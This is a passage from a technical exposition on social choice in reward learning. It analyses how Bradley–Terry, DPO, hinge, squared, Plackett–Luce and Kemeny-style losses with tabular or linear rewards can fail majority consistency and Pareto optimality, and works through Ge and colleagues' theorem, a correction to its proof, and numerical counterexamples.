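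π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/τ).

With only two responses, a and b, the fitted gap is the log-odds of a's win share. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability and τ is 10, the policy picks response a 53% of the time when its win share is 75%, and 61% of the time when its win share is 99%. The penalty works as intended in both cases. At 100%, the gap is infinite and stays infinite when divided by τ, so the policy never picks b, whatever the value of τ and however common b was in the reference model.

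A small sample can be unanimous even when the population is not. If 80% of voters prefer a to b and the developer asks five of them, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five choose a. If the developer asks only one, the sample share is always 0% or 100%.

They tested this by training small DPO policies on three responses, with one label per pair following the order a ≻ b ≻ c. The policy converged to choosing a every time, for every τ they tried. They argue that RLHF is less prone to this collapse because developers regularize the reward model and in practice its rewards stay finite, whereas DPO has no separate reward model to regularize. Stopping training early helps both methods. They also propose a replacement for DPO that uses a squared loss with a finite target.

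The argument is sound for these datasets, but a unanimous pair is not enough to overcome the penalty. In the Shared pair profile, the fitted gap on the unanimous pair is 1.52. With τ at 10 and a reference policy that gives a and b equal probability, the trained policy would be only about 1.16 times as likely to produce a as b. The gap is infinite only if no chain of wins leads from b back to a, which is common when each response appears in only one or two comparisons and has its own free reward. Shared parameters make an infinite gap less likely, because comparisons on other prompts can pull the same parameters the other way.

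### Why a lopsided vote should count for more

There is a good case for giving near-unanimous comparisons more weight. If 100 voters chose at random, the probability that at least 51 would pick option a is 46%, and the probability that at least 99 would is about 8 in 10²⁹. A 51 to 49 vote is therefore almost no evidence that a is better, while a 99 to 1 vote is overwhelming evidence. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the log-odds are also exactly the right targets, since they equal the real differences in reward.

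The weighting can be defended even if the votes express values rather than noisy estimates. Suppose each pair in the length example has 100 voters. Ranking the longer response first contradicts one voter on the first prompt and 51 on each of the other 48, for a total of 2,449 judgements. Ranking the shorter response first contradicts 99 voters on the first prompt and 49 on each of the others, for a total of 2,451. The fit agrees with the 99% majority and so contradicts fewer individual judgements, although it contradicts 48 majorities instead of one.

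Discarding the margins can also make the model misstate how many voters prefer a response. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting. With tabular rewards, this yields the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the length example, majority labeling turns every 51% into 100%. The fitted θ becomes −3.87, so the model predicts that 98% of voters prefer the shorter response on any prompt, although the original votes were almost evenly split on 48 prompts and favored the longer response on the remaining one.

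*Differential Voting* (2026) describes the shape of the loss as a normative choice about whether margins, wins or disagreements should dominate. Giving large margins more weight is hardest to defend near unanimity. Moving from 99 of 100 voters to all 100 changes one person's judgement, but it moves the target log-odds from 4.60 to infinity. The model needs an infinite value to reproduce a probability of 1, but such a jump is hard to justify as a measure of how much one more voter should matter.

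### A unanimous pair with almost no pull

A small feature difference can cancel all of this extra weight. Suppose every voter prefers a to b, but their features differ by only 0.01. At θ = 0, the pair's pull per comparison is 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.005, half that of a 51% pair whose responses are one unit apart. The unanimous pair's target is infinite, but even a predicted share of 99% requires a θ of about 460 along that difference, which would push the predicted shares for pairs further apart along it extremely close to 0% or 100%. At ordinary values of θ, the predicted share stays close to 50% and the loss close to ln 2, whichever response has the higher reward.

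Xie and colleagues measured this effect on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient was larger when the responses' features were further apart. The reasoning category had the closest pairs and the smallest gradients, since a correct solution and a subtly wrong one can look almost identical. Training reward models with each pair's loss divided by its feature distance improved results in that category by more than 5%. Their data don't show whether different voters agreed on a pair, but the arithmetic is the same when they all agree.

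With a single feature, voters with linear preferences who agree on one pair agree on every pair, so that pair can't conflict with the others. With two features, voters can disagree about every distant pair and still agree about a close one. The distant pairs can then determine which of the two close responses gets the higher reward.

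## The 2024 result: a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

With complete comparisons, a tabular reward always scores a above b if every voter prefers a to b. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can fail for linear rewards. They construct a profile in which each voter's complete ranking of the responses comes from some linear reward, yet the linear reward that best fits all the rankings scores b above a even though every voter prefers a.

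### Linear voters and a linear reward

In their model, each voter also has a linear reward, with their own parameter vector, and ranks the responses by that reward. The developer sees only the rankings, and so knows that a voter prefers a to b but not by how much. The developer must use these rankings to choose a single θ, and the two tests depend only on the order in which θ·x places the responses.

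Whether θ scores a above b depends on which side of the hyperplane perpendicular to x(a) − x(b) it lies on. The hyperplanes for all pairs divide the parameter space into regions, each with its own ranking. For a fixed number of features, the number of regions grows only polynomially in the number of responses m, while there are m! possible rankings. With many responses and few features, therefore, no θ produces most of the rankings. Ge and colleagues call a ranking feasible if some θ produces it without ties, and assume that every voter's ranking is feasible.

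These assumptions are favourable to the fitted reward. The developer has everyone's complete ranking, whereas real annotators label a few pairs each. Any single voter's θ would also pass the Pareto test, so if the fitted reward fails it, the reason can't be missing comparisons or a lack of suitable parameters.

Majority rankings don't have this protection. In one of the paper's examples, six responses sit one unit from the origin along three axes, in both directions, and a seventh sits at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Each of three voters ranks a different axis response first and the seventh response second, so the seventh beats every other response by at least two votes to one. But its reward is (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4, which is always less than the largest of |θ₁|, |θ₂| and |θ₃|, and some axis response has that larger reward. No linear reward can therefore rank the seventh response first, even though it is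 the Condorcet winner. Pairwise majority consistency exempts such cases, so it can be violated only when the majority ranking is feasible.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any rule that chooses θ to minimize

Σ n(a,b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), summed over all ordered pairs (a,b),

where ℓ is a nonnegative function. For Bradley–Terry, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + exp(t)). Ge and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states that the rule fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency if

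- ℓ(t) is below ℓ(0) for some t, and
- ℓ is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

The first condition excludes losses for which θ = 0 is optimal, because θ = 0 gives every response the same reward, which is compatible with any ranking. The second allows a strictly convex loss to rise again when a reward gap in the voter's favour becomes too large. The Bradley–Terry, hinge and squared losses all meet both conditions. The theorem does not cover non-convex losses, although Ge and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as covering all reasonable loss-based methods.

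Failing a test here means failing it on at least one profile. The theorem does not estimate how often such profiles occur.

### The proof

The construction starts with three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A share p of the voters, more than half, ranks a ≻ b ≻ c, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. The majority's win share is therefore p on all three pairs. A reward gap of t in the majority's favour costs

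g(t) = p · ℓ(−t) + (1 − p) · ℓ(t)

on any of the pairs. Since c lies at the origin, its reward is always zero, and the total loss is g(r(a) − r(b)) + g(r(a)) + g(r(b)).

Linearity does not restrict the fit yet. For any desired rewards of a and b, the parameters θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a) produce them. Because g is convex,

2 · g(r(a)/2) ≤ g(r(a) − r(b)) + g(r(b)),

so moving b's reward to the midpoint between the rewards of a and c never increases the loss. Bradley–Terry's loss is strictly convex, which makes the midpoint the only optimum, and at the midpoint θ₂ = 0. With p = 2/3 the win shares are those of the Compromise profile, whose fitted rewards were 0.47 apart, so here θ = (0.47, 0).

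The fit gives the second feature zero weight. The voters split p to 1 − p both on a versus b and on b versus c, so the fit makes the two reward gaps equal. The gap between a and b is θ₁ and the gap between b and c is θ₁ + θ₂, so θ₂ must be zero. The majority voters might have the parameter (1, 1), under which the second gap is twice the first, but this can't be inferred from their rankings.

By Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, a nonzero θ respects every preference that all voters could share only if it is a sum of the voters' parameters with nonnegative weights. If the two groups have parameters (1, 1) and (−1, 0), all such sums satisfy θ₂ ≥ θ₁, but the fitted θ = (0.47, 0) does not. So there is a direction in feature space that every voter likes and the fitted reward penalizes. The rest of the proof places a pair of responses along that direction.

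A loss with flat or straight stretches may have several optimal θ. Ge and colleagues show that one can choose p so that every optimal θ has θ₁ above some positive number A₃ and θ₂ below some number A₄. They then pick δ between 0 and 1, small enough that δ · A₄ < A₃.

Next they add a near-copy of each response:

- a′ = a + (−ε, 0)
- b′ = b + (−ε, 0)
- c′ = c + (−ε, δε)

The majority ranks a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the minority ranks c′ ≻ c ≻ b′ ≻ b ≻ a′ ≻ a. Both groups prefer c′ to c, but they disagree on every other pair.

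Suppose first that ε is zero, so each copy is identical to its original. Every pair among the first three responses occurs four times, once for each choice of original or copy. Each of the three pairs that match a response with its own copy has a reward gap of zero for every θ, so it adds ℓ(0) to the loss. The loss for six responses is therefore four times the loss for three, plus 3ℓ(0), and the same values of θ minimize both. For any ε above zero, any of these minimizers would give c′ the reward ε(−θ₁ + δθ₂), which is negative because θ₁ > A₃ and δθ₂ < A₃. Response c has reward zero, so c′ would rank below it.

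It remains to show that the best θ stays close to the minimizers for ε = 0 when the copies actually move. Voters disagree about a and b and about b and c, so a large reward gap on either pair, in either direction, produces a large loss. This confines the best θ to a bounded region that does not depend on ε. The loss is also continuous in θ and ε, so the minimizers for small ε are close to those for ε = 0 by Berge's maximum theorem, a result on how optimal solutions respond to changes in a problem. The inequality −θ₁ + δθ₂ < 0 was strict, so it still holds for all θ close enough to the original minimizers. For a small enough ε, every best θ therefore scores c above c′, although every voter prefers c′.

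The same profile violates pairwise majority consistency. More than half of the voters share one ranking, so it is the majority ranking. That ranking is feasible and puts c′ above c.

In the remaining case, ℓ(t) is less than ℓ(0) for some positive t. The loss is then lower for some rewards that contradict the voter than for a tie, so the rule fails both tests with just one voter and two responses.

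### A sign error in the voters' parameters

The proof needs both rankings to be feasible. The minority's ranking comes from the parameter (−1, 0). For the majority, Ge and colleagues propose (1, 1) in a footnote and give the reward of c′ as (1 − δ)ε. The correct value is −ε + δε = (δ − 1)ε, which is negative when δ is below 1. A voter with parameter (1, 1) would therefore rank c above c′, and the preference for c′ over c would no longer be unanimous.

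Choosing the parameter (1, t) with t greater than 1/δ repairs the proof. The reward of c′ is then (δt − 1)ε, which is positive, and the other responses keep their intended order for every ε below 1. The rest of the proof uses only the rankings, so the theorem stands. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy also report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) that the proof's θ is incorrect but can be corrected.

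The repair is even simpler for Bradley–Terry. Since θ₂ is zero at the optimum for the first three responses, any positive δ works, and if δ is above 1, the parameter (1, 1) gives the right ranking. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) notes that voters with parameter (1, 1) need δ above 1 and uses δ = 2 in a simulation of the six responses.

Rawat set ε to 0.01, gave 60% of the voters the parameter (1, 1) and the rest (−1, 0), and added noise to their labels. He compared the Bradley–Terry fit with a voting rule from Ge and colleagues' paper that considers only linear rankings compatible with every unanimous preference. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the fit failed both tests in all thirty runs, while the voting rule always passed both. The fit's violations became more common as the data grew, so sampling error does not explain them. On the usual reading of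 his noise setting, however, voters picked c′ over c only about 62% of the time, so the fit contradicted the voters' unanimous underlying preferences but not unanimous labels.

### Four responses are enough

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that copying a single response is enough to cause the reversal. With only three responses, the fit respects unanimity because a linear reward is as flexible as a tabular one, unless the responses lie on a line. In that case, voters who agree on one pair agree on every pair, so the fit still respects unanimity.

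One Bradley–Terry example has four responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and c′ = (−0.001, 0.0015). Two thirds of the voters have the parameter (1, 1) and the other third have (−1, 0).

| Response | Reward for (1, 1) voters | Reward for (−1, 0) voters | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −2 | 0.875 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 0.523 |
| c′ | 0.0005 | 0.001 | −0.0001 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups prefer c′ to c. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted θ is about (0.352, 0.171), which gives c′ a reward of −0.352 · 0.001 + 0.171 · 0.0015, or about −0.0001. The majority ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the fitted ranking differs from it only by placing c above c′.

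The parameter differs from the earlier (0.47, 0) because only c has a copy. Comparisons with the region around the origin now count double, which gives the second feature some weight, but too little to score c′ above c. That would require θ₂ to be more than two thirds of θ₁.

A tabular reward fitted to the same votes puts c′ above c by 1.14 and predicts that c′ wins 76% of the time. The votes therefore contain clear evidence for c′, and the reversal occurs because the linear model has only two parameters to represent all four rewards.

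The reversal disappears if c′ moves further away in the same direction:

| c′ | Fitted θ | Reward of c′ minus reward of c |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.001, 0.0015) | (0.352, 0.171) | −0.0001 |
| (−0.005, 0.0075) | (0.338, 0.195) | −0.0002 |
| (−0.01, 0.015) | (0.321, 0.225) | +0.0002 |

The order changes when the first coordinate reaches about −0.0086. The pair's influence on θ grows with the distance between the two responses, and beyond that point it is strong enough to make θ rank them in the preferred order. Along this line of examples, the reward of c′ is never more than about 0.0002 below that of c.

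### Disagreement limits the length of θ

If all voters had the same ranking, the fit could keep lengthening θ, pushing the loss toward zero on even the closest pair. Pairs that voters disagree on keep the best θ finite, and Hollender and Kraiczy compare this implicit limit on its length to a budget. Pairs whose feature differences are long or point in common directions affect the loss most, so they have the most influence on θ's direction.

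The paper's example has a single voter, so nobody disagrees, and an explicit limit on θ. The voter has the parameter (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1. The responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), where δ is very small, and the voter ranks them a ≻ c ≻ b. Without a limit on θ, Bradley–Terry would recover this ranking, because a single voter's data are separable. The example instead requires θ to have length 1. The two comparisons won by a each have a loss close to ln(1 + exp(−θ₁)), which is smallest when θ₁ is as large as possible. The comparison between c and b has a loss close to ln 2 whatever θ is. As δ shrinks, the best θ therefore approaches (1, 0), which gives c a reward of about −δ and ranks it below b, reversing the voter's preference. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the best θ is about (1.000, 0.004), and c's reward is about 0.01 below b's.

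In this example, the fitted reward puts all its weight on the first feature because this improves the fit on the two long comparisons. Putting weight on the second feature would settle the order of b and c, but would improve the overall fit very little.

The four-response instance has no explicit limit, but the pulls of its pairs, measured per comparison, show the same imbalance.

| Pair | Length of feature difference | Strength of pull at the fit |
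|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1.00 | 0.080 |
| a and c | 2.24 | 0.088 |
| b and c | 1.41 | 0.055 |
| c′ and c | 0.0018 | 0.0009 |

The pulls of the disputed pairs largely cancel at a θ that ranks the unanimous pair in the wrong order. The unanimous pair has the largest prediction error, 50 percentage points compared with at most 8 for the others, but its feature difference is so short that its pull is the weakest by a factor of about 60.

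The direction of θ decides the order of c and c′, since multiplying θ by a positive number changes its length but leaves all orders unchanged. The limit on length still matters because the fit cannot simply add weight to the second feature. With θ₁ at 0.352, θ₂ would have to rise from 0.171 to 0.235 to put c′ ahead. That increase would also widen the majority's lead for a over c, which the fit already overstates.

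### Whether only near-duplicates are at risk

One objection is that the theorem concerns pairs whose ranking has little practical effect. In the four-response instance, the fitted reward for c′ is only 0.0001 lower than for c. The model therefore predicts that c′ wins 49.998% of the time, which is practically a tie. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and the KL penalty is τ = 0.1, the trained policy would produce c only 0.1% more often than c′.

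Requiring c′ to score at least as high as c would also barely worsen the fit, raising the total loss per voter, summed over the six pairs, from 3.9029 to 3.9031. Noise in actual training could easily exceed this difference. In Rawat's simulation, the fit and the voting rule that respects unanimity both ranked response a first, so the violation did not change the top response.

The failure does not depend on these features of the instances. For example, the developer can move the reversed pair to the top of the ranking by replacing c′ with a copy of a at a′ = (1.99, 1.015), which both groups of voters prefer to a. The fitted θ is then about (0.50, −0.11), and the ranking is a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ c, so every voter prefers a′ to the highest-scoring response. The reversed gap is about 0.007, some seventy times larger than before, while the copy is ten times further from its original. A developer who generates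 several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward would always pick a over a′, however small the gap.

Large gaps are also possible if the dataset contains enough other responses. Suppose the voters are the same as before, and there are 100 responses packed tightly around each of the points (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), plus a single response at (−1, 1.5). All the voters prefer the single response to each of the 100 around the origin, and it is very different from them. On complete comparisons, the fitted θ is about (0.41, 0.11), which scores the single response 0.24 below the ones around the origin. The model therefore predicts that the single response wins only 44% of its comparisons with them, although it wins them all.

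The reversal here depends on the number of comparisons. The three clusters produce 30,000 disputed pairs, while only 100 pairs compare the single response with the cluster around the origin. These unanimous pairs now have long feature differences, but there are too few of them to redirect θ. The reversal requires about 40 responses in each cluster; with fewer, the learned reward follows the unanimous preference. A large number of disputed pairs can make the unanimous pairs' influence as small as necessary, but the original proof uses near-copies because they do this with only a few responses.

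This example is also artificial in one respect, since its responses cluster around three points and leave most directions almost unexplored. Hollender and Kraiczy found that more evenly spread comparisons can restore unanimity for linear rewards, but polynomial rewards of bounded degree and small neural networks can still violate it.

Two responses with similar features also aren't necessarily equally good. The distance between c and c′ depends on the embedding, the part of the model that turns a response into its feature vector. In reasoning pairs like those Xie and colleagues measured, everyone may agree that the correct solution is better than the subtly wrong one, and that difference may be the only one that matters to the user.

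A coarser embedding would not solve this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies rewards of the form g(φ(x, y)), where φ embeds a prompt x and a response y, and g is a small scoring function. Two responses with the same embedding get the same reward. If φ gave c and c′ the same embedding, their rewards would tie instead of reversing the unanimous preference. The tie would still fail the Pareto test, which requires a strictly higher reward for c′.

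Dong and colleagues study the reward's excess loss, which is its loss beyond that of a model that predicts every win share exactly. They split it into two parts. The first measures the preferences that the embedding hides by merging responses. The second measures how far the remaining win shares are from any that a single scale of rewards can produce. As the embedding distinguishes more responses, their lower bound on the first part falls, but their lower bound on the second rises because a finer embedding can expose majority cycles. In their experiments on the Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench preference datasets, an embedding of intermediate size often had the lowest total. However, total loss is a poor guide to whether the reward respects unanimous preferences. A merged pair on which all voters agree has a loss of ln 2 per comparison, and the reversed pair in the four-response instance has a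 loss only 0.00005 higher.

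## Whether other losses avoid the failures

Besides Bradley–Terry, developers use hinge losses, squared losses and models of whole rankings to turn comparisons into rewards. All of these can still produce both failures. With tabular rewards, each will fail to rank a majority winner alone in first place on some profile, and with linear rewards, each can reverse a unanimous preference.

### Three alternatives on the 100-voter profile

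For each comparison, let t be the reward of the rejected response minus the reward of the chosen one. The Bradley–Terry loss is ln(1 + exp(t)). The hinge loss is max(0, 1 + t), which is zero when the chosen response's reward is higher by at least 1. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) trains language models with a loss of this type, using log-probabilities as rewards. The squared loss is (1 + t)², which is smallest when the chosen response's reward is higher by exactly 1 and increases if the difference is larger. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a replacement for DPO, uses a squared loss with a different target difference, which only rescales the rewards.

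The Plackett–Luce model describes whole rankings instead of pairs. A voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to exp(r), then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Fitting the model maximizes the probability of the recorded rankings. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, so the two differ only if the developer collects longer rankings and does not split them into pairs. DPO also has a Plackett–Luce version.

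In the earlier profile of 100 voters, 51 rank a first, yet Bradley–Terry puts b on top. The other losses give these rewards, of which only the differences matter:

| Loss | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.78 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.33 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared loss always ranks by Borda count on complete comparisons. If a leads b by d and has win share w, the average loss on the pair is (d − (2w − 1))² plus a constant, so the pair's target is the vote margin 2w − 1. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero, with rewards that average zero over m responses, gives

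r(a) = (2 · Borda(a) − (m − 1)) / m.

The squared loss therefore contradicts the majority on exactly the same profiles as Bradley–Terry. But it avoids infinite rewards, because the target is only 1 even for a unanimous pair.

Plackett–Luce gives weights exp(r) of about 3.42 for b, 1.33 for a and 1 for c. It predicts that 23% of voters rank a first, but 51% do. When the model is fitted, the number of times voters pick each response must equal the model's expected number. A ranking of three responses contains only two picks, because the last place is forced. Voters pick b 99 times, a 51 times and c 50 times. A first place counts as one pick here, but would count as two wins if the ranking were split into pairs.

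This can make Plackett–Luce less responsive to majorities than Bradley–Terry. Suppose 68 voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c and 32 rank b ≻ c ≻ a. The Borda counts are 1.36 for a and 1.32 for b, so Bradley–Terry ranks a first. Plackett–Luce ranks b first, with weights of 3.97 for b and 3.71 for a, although more than two thirds of the voters prefer a to both alternatives. Plackett–Luce ranks a first only if at least 70 of the 100 voters have the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c.

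Plackett–Luce uses information that pair counts discard, so it distinguishes the Favourite and Compromise profiles, which have identical win shares. But a's lead over c is smaller in Favourite (0.60), where two of three voters rank a first, than in Compromise (1.26), where only one does and nobody ranks a last.

The hinge loss gives a and b equal rewards in the 100-voter profile, which fails pairwise majority consistency but does not reverse the majority's preference. Adding a fourth response can reverse it. If 51 voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and 49 rank b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a, the fitted rewards are 2 for b, 1 for a and c, and 0 for d, so b gets a higher reward than a although 51 voters prefer a.

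On a disputed pair, the hinge loss is smallest when the majority's choice leads by exactly 1, however large the majority. The unanimous preferences for b over c and c over d spread b, c and d over two units, so a cannot lead each of them by exactly 1. Because a's majorities are narrow, each unit of its lead over d beyond 1 adds 0.49 to the loss per voter, while each unit by which its lead over b or c falls short of 1 adds only 0.02, as long as a trails that response by less than 1. The fit therefore places a just one unit above d.

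### Unanimous preferences under an exchange of rewards

Plackett–Luce with tabular rewards respects every unanimous preference when voters submit full rankings. One can show this by assuming that every voter ranks a above b but the fit gives b the higher weight, then comparing the probability of each ranking before and after swapping the two weights.

That probability is a fraction. Its numerator is the product of all the weights, which the swap does not change. Its denominator is the product, over all picks, of the total weight of the responses still available. The swap leaves this total unchanged while both a and b are available, and after both have been picked. From the pick after a through the pick that takes b, only b of the two is available, and the swap has reduced its weight, so the total is smaller. Every ranking includes at least one such pick, so the swap shrinks every denominator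 and makes every ranking more probable. The original weights were therefore not the best ones.

A tie is also impossible. If a and b have equal rewards, raising r(a) slightly and lowering r(b) by the same amount leaves the numerator unchanged and barely changes the combined weight of a and b. But every total that contains b without a falls in proportion to the step, so the likelihood rises.

The same swap works for any nondecreasing loss ℓ(t), provided voters rank all responses and the loss includes every pair. Suppose again that r(b) > r(a) although every voter prefers a to b.

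- A third response that a voter ranks above both or below both contributes the same total before and after the swap.
- For a third response ranked between a and b, both losses stay the same or fall.
- The loss on a versus b itself falls from ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) to ℓ(r(a) − r(b)), or stays the same.

For the hinge loss, the drop on the last pair is always strict, so it never puts b above a. It can tie them, however. Consider six voters and six responses:

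- 2 voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ f
- 2 voters rank a ≻ b ≻ f ≻ e ≻ d ≻ c
- 1 voter ranks c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ f ≻ a ≻ b
- 1 voter ranks f ≻ e ≻ d ≻ c ≻ a ≻ b

All six voters prefer a to b, yet every optimal set of hinge rewards ties them. One such set gives a and b a reward of 1 and the other four responses 0. Placing a one unit above b would lower the loss on that pair by 1 per voter. But a and b each beat the other four responses by two to one, and the hinge loss on each of those pairs is lowest when the lead is exactly 1. Raising a or lowering b by one unit would therefore add 1/3 per voter to the loss for each of the four responses, or 4/3 per voter in total. Pareto optimality requires a strictly higher reward for a, so the hinge loss fails it here.

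*Differential Voting* lists the hinge loss as Borda-like and Pareto optimal, but this profile is a counterexample to both, because the hinge loss ties a and b even though a is unanimously preferred and has a Borda count higher by 1. A smooth loss that is strictly rising at zero cannot produce such a tie, because separating a and b slightly reduces the loss on that pair to first order and does not raise the loss on comparisons with other responses to first order. The hinge loss can produce the tie because its kink lies at the score differences between this pair and the other responses, so separating a and b does raise the loss on those comparisons to first order.

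### Linear rewards

The exchange argument requires a reward model that can swap the rewards of two responses without changing the others. A linear reward model usually cannot do this, because every change in θ also changes the rewards of other responses.

Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues covers the hinge loss, the squared loss and the exponential loss exp(t) as well as Bradley–Terry, so all four fail both tests for linear rewards. But the failing profile may depend on the loss, and the Bradley–Terry example shows why that matters. Its four responses are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and c′ = (−0.001, 0.0015). One bloc of voters has the parameter (1, 1), the other has (−1, 0), and both prefer c′ to c.

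| Loss | Share in the (1, 1) bloc | Fitted θ | Reward of c′ minus reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2/3 | (0.352, 0.171) | −0.0001 |
| Squared | 2/3 | (0.165, 0.086) | −0.00004 |
| Hinge | 2/3 | (0.0015, 0.9985) | +0.0015 |
| Hinge | 4/5 | (1, 0) | −0.001 |
| Plackett–Luce | 2/3 | (0.03, 0.81) | +0.0012 |
| Plackett–Luce | 19/20 | (1.93, 1.07) | −0.0003 |

With a two-thirds majority, the hinge loss ranks c′ correctly but nearly ties a and b. With a four-fifths majority, a gap of less than 1 between a and b adds too much loss, so the fit puts all its weight on the first feature and ranks the unanimous pair in the wrong order.

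The squared loss can also contradict a single voter, or a population that agrees on everything. If everybody has the parameter (1, 1), the squared loss on these four responses gives θ of about (0.498, 0.253), which still places c above c′. Every pair has a target lead of 1, and reaching it on the almost identical pair would require a very long θ that ruins the fit on the other five pairs. Bradley–Terry avoids this because a unanimous population's votes are separable.

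Theorem 3.1 does not apply to Plackett–Luce on rankings longer than two, because the probability of a ranking is not a product of separate terms for each pair. The reversal can still happen, as the last row of the table shows. In that case, the larger bloc holds 19 of every 20 voters and its ranking is also the majority ranking, so the fit fails both tests. This is only one worked profile, and whether a general theorem holds remains open. In particular, no result here establishes when the failure occurs if voters rank short lists drawn from many prompts instead of one complete list.

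### Losses that are not convex

A loss can also count disagreements, adding 1 each time the rewards contradict a voter on a pair. Minimizing this count gives Kemeny's voting rule. This loss is not convex, so Theorem 3.1 does not cover it.

*Differential Voting* replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with the smooth curve σ(t/τ), where τ sets how gradual the change is, and calls the result soft Kemeny. With tabular rewards, it satisfies pairwise majority consistency. If a beats b with win share w and a's reward is higher by d, the average loss on the pair is w − (2w − 1) · σ(d/τ), which approaches 1 − w as d grows. Rewards that follow a majority ranking can approach this minimum on every pair at once. Rewards that contradict it leave at least one pair with a loss of 1/2 or more. On the 100-voter profile, the loss therefore favours a ≻ b ≻ c.

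Soft Kemeny is harder to train with than Bradley–Terry. The slope of its loss is largest at a tie and shrinks as the reward gap grows in either direction, so a pair that the model ranks badly wrong has almost no influence on training. When the wrong response leads by 5τ, the slope is less than 3% of its value at a tie, whereas the Bradley–Terry slope is close to its maximum. *Differential Voting* makes claims only about the rewards that minimize the loss, not about whether training will find them. Its experiments used five to nine responses, each with its own freely adjustable reward. When the data mixed several groups' preferences, soft Kemeny always ranked a Condorcet winner first if one existed, and Bradley–Terry often did not.

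*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this approach as turning the choice of a voting rule into the choice of a loss. It lists as an open problem how to certify that a learned rule satisfies such axioms in untested cases.

With linear rewards, counting disagreements preserves pairwise majority consistency, as Ge and colleagues prove, but not Pareto optimality. Their counterexample has 20 responses, seven features and six voters. Response 1 depends only on θ₁ and response 2 only on θ₂, with equal scale, and all six voters have θ₁ > θ₂. The other 18 responses form six groups of three. Each group tests one further inequality in the chain

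θ₂ > θ₃ > θ₄ > θ₅ > θ₆ > θ₇ > θ₁.

Five of the six voters agree with each of these inequalities, and a different voter rejects each one.

Adding θ₁ > θ₂ to the chain creates a cycle, so any θ must violate at least one of the inequalities. Violating one that five voters support reverses three pairs of responses, and each reversal adds a net four disagreements, for a total of 12. Violating the unanimous one, θ₁ > θ₂, reverses only responses 1 and 2, which adds six disagreements. Linear Kemeny therefore places response 2 above response 1, although all six voters rank response 1 first.

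This failure is more serious than the one with c and c′ because the two responses are far apart in feature space and the reversal changes the top of the ranking. It requires only that the data contain one comparison for the unanimous preference and three for each conflicting majority preference.

*Differential Voting* proves that, as τ shrinks to zero, soft Kemeny selects among the rankings its reward model can produce in the same way as Kemeny's rule. With linear rewards, it therefore has this failure in that limit. The paper's summary table nevertheless marks linear Kemeny as Pareto optimal, which is true of Kemeny's rule with free rewards but not with linear ones. The counterexample concerns only this loss, and whether some other non-convex pairwise loss passes both tests for linear rewards remains open.

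### Counting only majorities

Ge and colleagues tried another change, which keeps the loss function but alters what it counts. Instead of charging for every voter who disagrees with the rewards, it charges once for each pair on which the rewards disagree with the majority:

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), summed over all pairs where a majority prefers a to b.

This restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards if ℓ never decreases and ℓ(0) is above the lowest possible value of ℓ (their Theorem 3.6). If θ produces the majority ranking, multiplying it by a growing constant makes every lead grow without bound, so every term approaches that lowest value. Any θ that produces a different ranking has at least one pair in the wrong order or tied, and that pair's term is at least ℓ(0). Only the majority ranking can therefore approach the lowest total loss.

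The logistic and hinge losses satisfy these conditions. The squared loss does not, and the theorem fails for it. With the four responses above, the majority labels are the same as the votes of a single voter with parameter (1, 1), and the squared loss reverses that voter's preference for c′.

Nasipuri and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Xiao and colleagues to weight the Bradley–Terry loss by majority indicators. The weighted loss reproduces the Copeland rule and passes both tests when the reward class is unrestricted.

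With linear rewards, however, no such method can also guarantee Pareto optimality. Theorem 3.7 covers every rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest and must return a ranking that some θ produces. Its proof uses nine responses in four dimensions. Responses p₁ to p₄ are the unit vectors along the four axes, four others are their negatives, and the ninth, s, is (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5).

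A majority prefers response s to each of the other responses, but every linear reward gives some axis response a higher reward than s, as in the earlier seven-response example. The rule must therefore rank some response above s.

For every response it might choose, Ge and colleagues construct a profile of five voters with the same majority directions in which all five prefer s to that response. Each voter ranks one of p₁ to p₄ first and s second, then the other three, then the opposite responses. A response that nobody ranks first is therefore unanimously worse than s. If the rule places p₂ above s, for instance, this profile makes the choice a violation:

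| Voters | First | Second | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p₁ | s | p₂ ≻ p₃ ≻ p₄ |
| 2 | p₃ | s | p₂ ≻ p₄ ≻ p₁ |
| 1 | p₄ | s | p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ |

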